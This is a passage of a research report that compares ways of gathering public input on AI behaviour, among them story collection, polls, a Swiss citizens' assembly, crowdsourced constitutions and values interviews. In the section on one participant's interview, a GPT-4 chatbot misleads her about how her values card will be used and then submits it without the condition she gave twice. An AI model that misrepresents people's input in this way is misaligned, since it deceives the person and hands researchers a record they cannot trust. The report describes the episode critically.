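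The 40% total partly reflects recruitment, because the researchers deliberately sought out married girls and men who had married Syrian girls. About 65% of the married girls' stories concerned child marriage. Excluding both groups, the share is still about 35%, calculated from the published counts. The subject was clearly on people's minds, but these figures don't show how common such marriages were.

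The tellers' own interpretations showed differences that a count of topics would have missed. Women and girls more often said that the girl in the story was protected too much, while men more often said she was not protected enough. One girl said she was 12 when her family fled to Lebanon, where an older man sexually harassed her and her parents then forced her to marry. She marked the story as one of too much protection. Without the story, her answer might suggest an overprotective family rather than a forced marriage. Men also tended to give money as the reason for events, while women and girls more often gave a mixture of money, safety and community expectations. Some girls had chosen to marry because their frightened parents would not let them leave the house.

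The comparison between the sexes has two weaknesses. Women interviewed the girls and mothers, and men interviewed the men, so some of the difference may be due to the interviewer. The researchers also ran statistical tests only on questions where the groups already looked different on a chart, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant. The difference over protection was clear enough (p < 0.001) that this selective testing probably doesn't explain it.

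*Implementation of a SenseMaker® research project among Syrian refugees in Lebanon* (Bakhache, Michael and colleagues, 2017) reports that twelve interviewers finished the fieldwork in seven weeks, and that the licence, hosting and analysis took about 10% of the budget. The researchers saved time by not transcribing and translating every story, but this meant that nobody had read them all. Many people placed their answers at the extremes of the triads and sliders, even though interviewers had been trained to explain the positions in between. The stories were shorter and sometimes less rich than those from ordinary interviews because interviewers didn't ask follow-up questions.

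Bartels recommends different programmes for different members of the family, such as job training for fathers and safe travel to school to address mothers' fears. The paper doesn't report that anyone adopted them.

### Small grants in Kansas

Our Tomorrows, run by researchers at the University of Kansas, went further towards acting on its stories. In 2019 Kansas received a grant to plan its services for young children. The project asked people to remember a time when their own family, or another they knew, was "thriving, or just surviving". After telling the story, they answered questions such as who should have made sure that the children thrived, using a triangle with government, the family, and friends and community at its corners. The project collected 2,279 stories from all 105 counties. In *Collaborative Generation*, Flinders and Counts give a figure of nearly 10,000 voices for the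 whole project, which includes later work in other states.

The team took packs of anonymous stories back to 14 local workshops, where residents and service providers sorted them and discussed what to do. The stories drew attention to specific obstacles, such as the difficulty renters had running licensed childcare in their homes. The project then offered grants of up to $2,000 for small local experiments and received 46 proposals, twice as many as expected.

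Triple-S never reached this step. Kansas had money set aside for acting on the stories, and the governor's office and several state agencies had backed the project from the start. That support may explain the different outcome better than anything about the questions, but the two projects differed in too many ways to be sure. Success also means something different here. Flinders and Counts report the number of proposals and describe greater commitment from officials, but they don't report what the experiments achieved or whether families were better off. They acknowledge that impact is hard to measure in this kind of work.

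### Who wrote the assessments

Nearly everything published about these projects comes from people who ran them, often with help from people close to the seller.

| Project | Who assessed it | Connection to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Triple-S | Casella and colleagues | Users of the tool. Co-author Irene Guijt was the project's lead consultant and its contact with Cognitive Edge |
| GlobalGiving | Its own staff, and a journalist for Stanford Social Innovation Review | Users of the tool. Guijt introduced GlobalGiving to Cognitive Edge and wrote a guide with Maxson |
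| Lebanon | Bartels; Bakhache and colleagues | Users of the tool. They thank Laurie Webster, whom the Triple-S report lists as a Cognitive Edge analyst |
| Our Tomorrows | Flinders and Counts | Users of the tool. The Cynefin Centre, part of the seller's network, gave advice |

Guijt is also the first author of the practical guide to designing such projects. She deserves credit for her part in the Triple-S report, since consultants seldom put their names to a published failure. Her involvement may also help explain why the report attributes the failure more to training and staffing than to the method. Michael Quinn Patton, an outside evaluation specialist, assessed GlobalGiving's use of SenseMaker, but Casella and colleagues list his commentary as an internal document.

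The academic literature has similar problems. Half of the people who wrote *Making Sense of Complexity* have commercial ties to the tool. In the paper's published peer review, one of the two reviewers gave the first draft 1 out of 5 for whether the evidence supported the conclusion, then accepted the paper after revisions. The method's own wiki page, *SenseMaker*, now quotes the paper to support the claim that self-signification allows "more objective analysis". The page credits the paper to "Van der Merwe et al", without naming Snowden, a co-author.

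Researchers who did not create the tool repeat such claims. *The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women* describes the method as robust against the tendency to give socially desirable answers, on the grounds that the options are worded in a balanced way. Showing that people answer more honestly would require a measurement.

### The missing comparison with a survey

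No published study appears to have tested SenseMaker against an ordinary survey on the same subject with comparable groups of people. Claims that it works better are based on experience. Bakhache and colleagues judged it efficient compared with their earlier research, and Maxson estimated that using stories could make evaluation cost about 5% as much as traditional methods.

A World Bank blog describes an experiment with GlobalGiving's partner organisations that used text messages instead of stories. The researchers randomly chose some of the organisations to collect feedback from the people they served, but more than half of the chosen organisations refused. Too few remained to show whether feedback improved services or affected donations.

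A fair trial would need at least three groups. The first would answer fixed questions, the second would answer the same questions and then an open one, and the third would tell stories and interpret them with triads. The second group matters because the most striking discoveries in these projects, such as child marriage in Lebanon and police violence in Kenya, came from asking an open question, so an ordinary survey with a comment box might also have found them. But that survey would not have recorded how the tellers judged the events, and in Lebanon men and women judged them differently.

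## What do polls, citizens' assemblies and crowdsourced constitutions return?

A story collection gives its organisers hundreds of accounts to read and plots of dots to interpret. Polls, citizens' assemblies and crowdsourced constitutions produce shorter results that a company or government can use sooner, but those results leave out most of people's experiences. Four exercises since 2023 show what these methods produce.

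| Exercise | What people did | Who took part | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, 2025 | Chose from fixed lists and marked scales | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Percentages, by group and by state |
| Citizens' assembly, 2025 | Heard experts, discussed and drafted text for four days | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | 20 proposals to government and society |
| Crowdsourced constitution, 2023 | Voted on short statements and added their own | 1,002 American adults | A list of principles and a model trained on it |
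| Ranking study, 2025 | Ranked four answers to each prompt | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Proposed changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |

### Percentages from a poll

The polling company YouGov ran Anthropic's survey on its online panel. It drew 52 samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. Anthropic splits the results by party, education, state and AI use.

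A figure like the 64% who worry about job loss depends heavily on how worry is defined. Respondents rated their worry about each harm they flagged on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point, so a person who is "somewhat worried" counts as much as one who is extremely worried. A stricter cut-off would give a lower figure and might change the order of the fears.

Only 15% of people trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, but trust in government is only slightly higher, at 19% for state and local governments and 20% for the federal government. International bodies also got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Yet 71% want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. People may want the government to restrain companies without trusting it to do so well, but the percentages don't show their reasons.

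Fixed questions allow comparisons that a few hundred stories would probably miss. In Anthropic's survey, 56% of respondents worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves. About a fifth of this group expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. Another possible explanation is that people who use AI a lot rely on it more and fear it less. Among those who use it daily at work, 46% worry about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work.

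A developer can learn little from this about how a chatbot should behave. When asked what would help ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Those are decisions for legislators and company boards. The fear of dependency is more relevant to a chatbot's replies. It could be a reason for an assistant to explain a calculation instead of giving the result, to add a warning, or to let users decide how much help they want, but the 56% figure doesn't show which of these behaviors people would prefer.

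### Proposals from a citizens' assembly

The Swiss exercise combined a survey with an assembly, so it shows what discussion can add. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of the respondents, about one in 40 of those invited, were willing and able to attend for four days.

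The organisers then chose 40 members by weighted lottery. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position, and replaced anyone who declined by the same method. The weighting corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers, reducing the share of university graduates from 49% of the people available to 37.5% of the assembly.

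The members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts and worked in small groups to name the main issues, which they reduced to eight clusters by vote. On the third day they narrowed these to five by merging and debating them, and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted where they had to choose between them, and edited the wording together.

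They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label that certifies work as human-made, and more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people keep meeting each other. (The report counts 20 proposals, but its English translation lists 19.)

Some of these ideas went beyond the survey, whose lists of six possible problems and six policy priorities did not mention authorship or human company. The assembly raised them through open discussion, without collecting micro-narratives. Snowden's complaint that whoever writes a questionnaire fixes the possible answers in advance therefore supports open discussion as much as it supports stories.

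The survey also gives reason to be cautious about rankings of public fears. Job loss, the most common fear in Anthropic's poll, came fifth of the six problems in Switzerland. Malicious use, such as hacking, came first, with 81% of respondents very or extremely concerned. Opinion may differ between the two countries, but the questions also differed. Anthropic offered 20 harms and counted mild worry, while the Swiss organisers offered six and counted only strong concern. The Swiss survey's response rate was about 10%, so it may also have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

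The people who teach an assembly's members also frame the issues for them. In one proposal, the members called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open language model, as examples. An EPFL professor had given the opening lecture, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The members may have reached this view on its merits, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey, at 57%. But an assembly at another institution might have named other recipients.

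The 39 members who completed an exit questionnaire rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that they didn't feel openly pressured, but it is weaker evidence that nothing important was left out, since people can't easily notice what they weren't told. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of this shift came from learning the facts and how much from the choice of speakers. The shift fits Nelson's point that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn.

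The assembly did better on interpretation. Its members approved the final French wording themselves, so no researcher had to guess afterwards what they meant. They rated their satisfaction with the report at 10.4 out of 11.

However, the proposals give developers very little guidance on how a model should answer. They address governments, schools, unions and associations. The preamble comes closer, as it calls on people to avoid humanising AI and opposes AI that makes decisions in their place. The clearest instruction for a chatbot in the report comes from the survey, in which 90% agreed that AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

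### Rules that the public voted on

*Collective Constitutional AI* aimed to produce something a developer could use directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI because of problems with the data in a pilot.

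Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, insults, and statements that were irrelevant or impossible to understand, leaving 275.

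Whether a statement was relevant depended on what the technology could do. The researchers dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model could not report anything. Many AI agents can now send emails and use other software, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a serious question.

### How Polis groups voters

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person on a flat map along those directions. People who voted alike end up close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The groups depend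 only on votes, not on age, party or religion.

This produced groups of 708 and 386 people, which add up to 1,094, not the 1,002 participants. With about 38 votes per person on 275 statements, at least 86% of the table of votes was empty, so a person's place on the map depended on a small share of the statements.

The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. They estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it and multiplied the probabilities:

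Consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying makes it fall sharply if support is low in either group. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement. Overall support is about 88%, but the score is only 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores about 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though the first has slightly more support overall.

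*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group to pass. But it protects only minorities that the clustering detects. If 30 people in the group of 708 share a strong objection for religious reasons, their votes can lower that group's support by only about four percentage points. The scoring also ignores how strongly people feel.

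The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 with two groups but about 0.61 with three. Scores therefore can't be compared directly between exercises with different numbers of groups, and a fixed cut-off would be harder to pass in a more divided population.

### From statements to principles

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution rather than on a theory of how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They did this both to make the two constitutions comparable and because their training method was more likely to work on a text of similar length and density.

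Three people independently merged statements that made the same point, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers reworded each resulting statement as an instruction for comparing answers, so that "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible and acknowledged that each step left room for their own judgment.

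About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, and it included a principle about being accessible and flexible towards people with disabilities. It also described what the model should do more often than Anthropic's, which focused on what to avoid.

Participants agreed on most statements. The researchers scored division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines. That may be too hopeful, since many of the statements were general, and they warn that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

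Two of the public's principles could support different answers to the woman who asked about her father's heart tablets. One is to prefer the response least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid, which could justify sending her to a doctor. The other is to help with questions in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest way, which could justify explaining the risk. The researchers didn't ask the public which principle should take priority when two conflict, so they left that choice to the model.

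### How the resulting model performed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps. Two of the tests measured knowledge and school mathematics. In the other two, people talked to two models at once and picked the better response. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

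| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules evidently did no damage to the model's abilities. The paper's abstract also calls the two models equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness, but on harmlessness the standard model had a small lead that was just statistically significant. A gap of 22 Elo points means that it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

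The public model showed less bias than the standard one on all nine of the social dimensions examined using BBQ, a test of social bias. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution specifically mentions. BBQ's questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a model might read that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi, then have to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

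However, the researchers compared only one model of each kind, so the results don't show how much bias scores would vary if they repeated the training with the same constitution. Nine improvements in one model are also weaker evidence than improvements in nine separate models. On BBQ, the unbiased response is often that the text doesn't provide the answer, so a model that had become more reluctant to take positions would score better even if it had not become fairer in other ways.

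In another test, the public model refused to give political opinions more often than the standard model did, which suggests that it had become more reluctant, at least about politics. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Training a model on people's rules, which here included a request for impartiality, is therefore different from training it to share their opinions.

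The public model gave fuller answers on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers attribute this to the same emphasis on objectivity, but they had chosen the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions.

They had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) still described this as a question nobody had investigated. In March 2026, OpenAI released such a test for its own Model Spec, called Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. A similar test of the 2023 models would have shown which of the public's rules had any effect.

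The experiment is now dated. Its models are several generations old, and Anthropic's current constitution is a reasoned text rather than a list like the one the public version imitated. An instruction to choose the most respectful response would be harder to fit into a reasoned text than to add to a list. Anthropic appears not to have published a second publicly written constitution. The closest successor came from OpenAI, which asked people to judge answers instead of writing rules.

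### Rankings of sample answers

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study saw prompts on which reasonable people might want different replies, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Models had written four answers to each prompt, mostly to represent different opinions about the best way to respond. Participants did not read the Model Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them could explain their choices in their native language.

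On average, participants agreed with the model that applied the Spec about 80% of the time. This figure probably refers to the six pairs in each set of four answers, and two random rankings would agree on half of those pairs on average. Participants and the model agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

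The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec's text matches public opinion. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned the preferences of similar people.

OpenAI used two procedures to turn disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the changes that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to those of participants. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the rankings and explanations, and a model checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated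 procedure missed this. But OpenAI wants to include more people, and no researcher could read everything from a much larger group.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that couldn't be seen in the data. The company was less willing to change rules that ranked high in the Spec's hierarchy.

One successful proposal concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, reproduces the earlier wording, which already allowed general persuasive content. In the October edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) clarified that this covers any political topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign, as long as the text is for a broad audience and doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular group. So a user can ask for a speech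 on why a certain candidate is the best choice. The same edition includes an example in which the model argues that conversion therapy is harmful. The study also found disagreement over criticism of pseudoscience, but this example may not have come from the study.

Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused. In one of the October Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer information on his interests and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibits campaigns from using its models to write messages for individuals or segments of voters, even if a human reviews each message.

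OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political persuasion can be defended on the grounds that participants judged single conversations, which can't show what millions of tailored messages would do to an election. OpenAI acknowledges that the study recorded individual preferences on particular prompts, which may not account for such effects. An assembly that had spent a day on the subject might have considered them, and if it had still wanted tailored persuasion, OpenAI would have had a harder time refusing.

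A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and safeguards. The October edition still prohibited erotica outside contexts such as science, history and art. The company made the final decision in all three cases. It clarified a permission it had already given, delayed a change it favoured, and rejected one it considered dangerous.

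Besides the limits on language and prompts, OpenAI admits that participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another, so they could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. And it worries that people may not see a largely automated process as legitimate, because its steps are hard to understand.

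Public consultation is one of several influences on the Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that earlier pilots with around 1,000 people led to some modifications. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing in such exercises, but it also listed internal problems, new policies and new products among the usual causes of changes. Its staff approve the final text. OpenAI does not appear to have published another round of public proposals for the Spec, though its researchers have returned to the 2025 data.

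### Criteria in the crowd's own words

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria that participants rated and wrote in 2025 into scoring guides for 986 prompts. The full version averages about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

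Contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 8 contributes 8 points. One that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 10, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. The 16 people therefore count only slightly more than the one person. This preserves unusual concerns, which is what Snowden wants from outlier stories, but it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes an odd criterion and rates it highly.

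To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings of the answers to a prompt, the scores matched the group's order for about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences much better than an individual's, as you would expect if people want different things.

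Unlike plain rankings, these guides let a developer see why an answer scored well and remove a criterion that seems wrong. They are also specific enough to use in training, although Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model might learn to produce long answers that cover every criterion.

A more serious weakness of the shorter version is that it can leave out points on which participants disagreed. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes one criterion that the model should state a clear moral objection and another that it should stay neutral and non-judgmental, and both have positive ratings. The short list includes neither. Its four criteria are that the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of hiring women and avoid encouraging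 job advertisements for men only. A developer who used the short list would get no guidance on whether the model should criticise the manager.

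## Has anyone collected stories to find out what people want from AI?

No published project appears to have used SenseMaker, or any other collection in which people interpret their own stories, to decide how an AI system should behave. Searches of the web and a large preprint archive in December 2026 found none, though a company could have run such a project privately. The Cynefin Co has written about stories and AI, but mainly to argue against letting AI interpret the stories, partly because any clusters it finds will reflect its training.

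One small study used most of this method. In *Navigating GenAI* (2025), a researcher and her tenth-grade daughter wrote together about the daughter's experiences with ChatGPT. The events were real and the daughter helped interpret them, but she was the only storyteller. Larger projects have asked hundreds or thousands of people, but each project left out some part of the method to do so.

### From an opinion to a values card

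Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, came closest to turning personal experience into instructions for a model. With support from an OpenAI programme on democratic input, they recruited 500 Americans who matched the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT, then discussed with a chatbot what a good answer should take into account. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

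The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was meant to elicit values in a narrow sense. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria, beyond the merely practical, that people use to make choices. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

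To find such criteria, the chatbot usually began by asking what people pay attention to when they make similar choices. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected. If they were stuck, it could ask for a personal story or about somebody they admired. Stories were one way to find a value, so a participant who answered the first questions well might never have told one. In a SenseMaker project, by contrast, everyone tells a story, and the story is part of the result.

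The software then wrote a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. The lists are more specific than a principle such as "be respectful", but they don't always suit a machine. The "Igniting Curiosity" card, for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, which ChatGPT can't see when it is reading typed text. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that people described what they themselves would do, and that the best values for a chatbot may be different.

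### One participant's interview

The paper reproduces one interview in full. The participant had chosen the question about abortion, and her first answer was "Do what Jesus would want you to do." She added that abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked for a personal experience of acting on these values, and she replied with a commandment. It asked again, this time about a difficult decision her faith had guided.

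She then said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then her faith had matured and she had stopped being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what stood out, she remembered how scared and worried she had been, and said she now thinks about how others would feel. A poll would have recorded only that she opposes abortion.

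Very little of this appears on the card. The chatbot titled it "Religious Adherence" and wrote that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card's list mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the user's beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. It leaves out her fear, her concern for other people and her change of mind, the parts that could have helped a model talk to a frightened girl in the same situation.

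She also said the card was right only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since the exercise was meant to produce one shared set of values for a model. When she refused again, the chatbot asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card without that condition.

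Many people would be glad the condition disappeared, since a chatbot that supported only Christians in their faith would serve others badly. But someone with the authority to drop it should have made that decision openly. Instead, the record suggests she approved a value she had objected to twice. If she had placed her own story in a triangle between "my fear", "other people's feelings" and "what the Bible teaches", her answer would at least have kept the parts the card left out.

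### Which value is wiser?

Merging cards that expressed the same value left 85 cards. To find out which values should take priority, the study used GPT-4 to write short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. In one, someone who has tried to instil discipline comes to think that curiosity is a better route to the same sense of achievement. Each participant read three of these stories and, for each, either said whether the person had become wiser or answered "not sure".

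When a majority said yes, the software drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the situation it applied to, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows, called the moral graph, shows which value people consider wiser in which situations. The list of principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* did not include this information.

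Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, a formula originally designed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if people judged it wiser than other cards that themselves score highly. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. If each judgment is drawn as an arrow pointing to the wiser card, A and D receive one arrow each. In the standard version of PageRank, 85% of each card's score passes along its outgoing arrows, and the rest is split equally among all the cards. If a card has no outgoing arrow, its whole score is split equally among all the cards. The resulting scores are about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores higher than A because D was judged wiser than A, which had itself been judged wiser than B.

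This assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. The assumption seems reasonable, though people's judgments don't always fit it. The graph contained one small loop, where following the arrows leads back to the starting point, and the researchers ignored the loop's arrows when calculating the ranking.

The researchers hoped that PageRank would bring out the views of people with relevant experience, without anyone appointing experts. To check, they found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", though only 22% of them, or about 13, produced it. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is attractive,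 but it concerns one value on one question. That isn't enough to support the claim in the paper's abstract that expert values "often" rise to the top.

Each arrow also rests on few judgments. Five hundred people reading three stories each make 1,500 judgments. That is fewer than 15 per arrow on average, because some of the judgments were about pairs of values that never received an arrow. A majority of a dozen people is weak evidence that Americans consider one value wiser than another.

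### What participants thought of it

About 89% of participants felt well represented. After seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their own value's place in the graph was fair. About 75% gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises on Polis, the voting site used for *Collective Constitutional AI*, with 300 Americans in each. The moral graph scored better on every relevant question.

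In an appendix, they treat the 89% who found their value's place fair as having endorsed the wiser value over their own. But someone could accept the outcome of a fair procedure and still prefer their original value. The ratings also don't show that the cards were accurate. The woman in the interview might have said she felt represented because the chatbot had listened to her for several minutes and produced a card about religion.

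In another test, participants saw a mixture of cards from their own question and from the other two, and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the result could equally mean that many cards were too general to relate to any particular question. If a value from a conversation about homework fits a question about abortion as well as the values people suggested for abortion, a developer may wonder how much the context contributed.

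The paper shows a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin, in which GPT-4 looked up suitable cards before each reply. It does not train a model on the graph, but it reports that training on a larger graph was under way.

### Anthropic's interviews with its users

Anthropic has collected far more accounts, using a version of Claude as the interviewer. Anthropic (2025) first tried this tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Claude drafts questions for researchers to revise, interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse the results. The company published the transcripts with the participants' consent, though publishing them carries some risk to participants' privacy.

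The trial's results are a reason to be cautious about people's accounts of their own behaviour. About 65% of participants described AI mainly as a collaborator, and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. The two groups of people differed, and users may rework Claude's output after the chat, either of which could help explain the gap. But people may also describe themselves as more involved than they are, and a story collection would have the same problem.

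In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries gave interviews in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes this as probably the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* found the claim plausible. One earlier record-holder, the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies about genocide, contains fewer than 60,000.

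The interviewer asked everyone about four things and adapted its follow-ups to the answers:

- their most recent use of an AI chatbot
- the help they would choose from AI if they had a magic wand
- any experience in which AI had already brought them closer to that wish
- possible developments in AI that would go against their hopes or values

People could answer the question about their most recent use in a few words, and the question about progress towards their wish was about good news. On its own, the question about unwelcome developments prompts a prediction, although follow-up questions sometimes brought out bad experiences. A SenseMaker prompt, by contrast, should let people describe either good or bad experiences.

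### What people wanted and feared

Claude sorted each person's main hope into a single category and their concerns into any number of categories. The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%) and help with organising daily life (13.5%). After follow-up questions, people who began by talking about productivity often turned out to want something else. For example, AI had allowed an office worker in Colombia to cook with her mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

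About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

These figures are much lower than those from Anthropic's poll of Americans, in which 64% worried about job loss, compared with 24.6% of North American interviewees. The gap can't be fully explained by the interviewees all being Claude users, because 54% of poll respondents who used AI every day at work also worried about job loss. The main reason is probably that the poll showed people a list of harms, while the interviewees had to bring the subject up themselves. A list reminds people of worries they might forget to mention, and an open question shows which worries come to mind first, so neither percentage is the true level of concern.

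Two less common concerns are more useful for deciding how a chatbot should reply. About 11.7% of interviewees complained that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. One American said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of family problems and "should have been more critical of me". A developer who addressed only one of these complaints could easily make the other worse. The interviewees' accounts might show when a user wants to be challenged, which the percentages don't.

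### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic also looked for pairs of benefits and harms that come from the same ability. About 33% of people mentioned learning as a benefit, and 17% worried that AI would weaken their ability to think. Most of those who mentioned learning had experienced the benefit themselves, while fewer than half of those who worried about thinking had seen the harm firsthand. People who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

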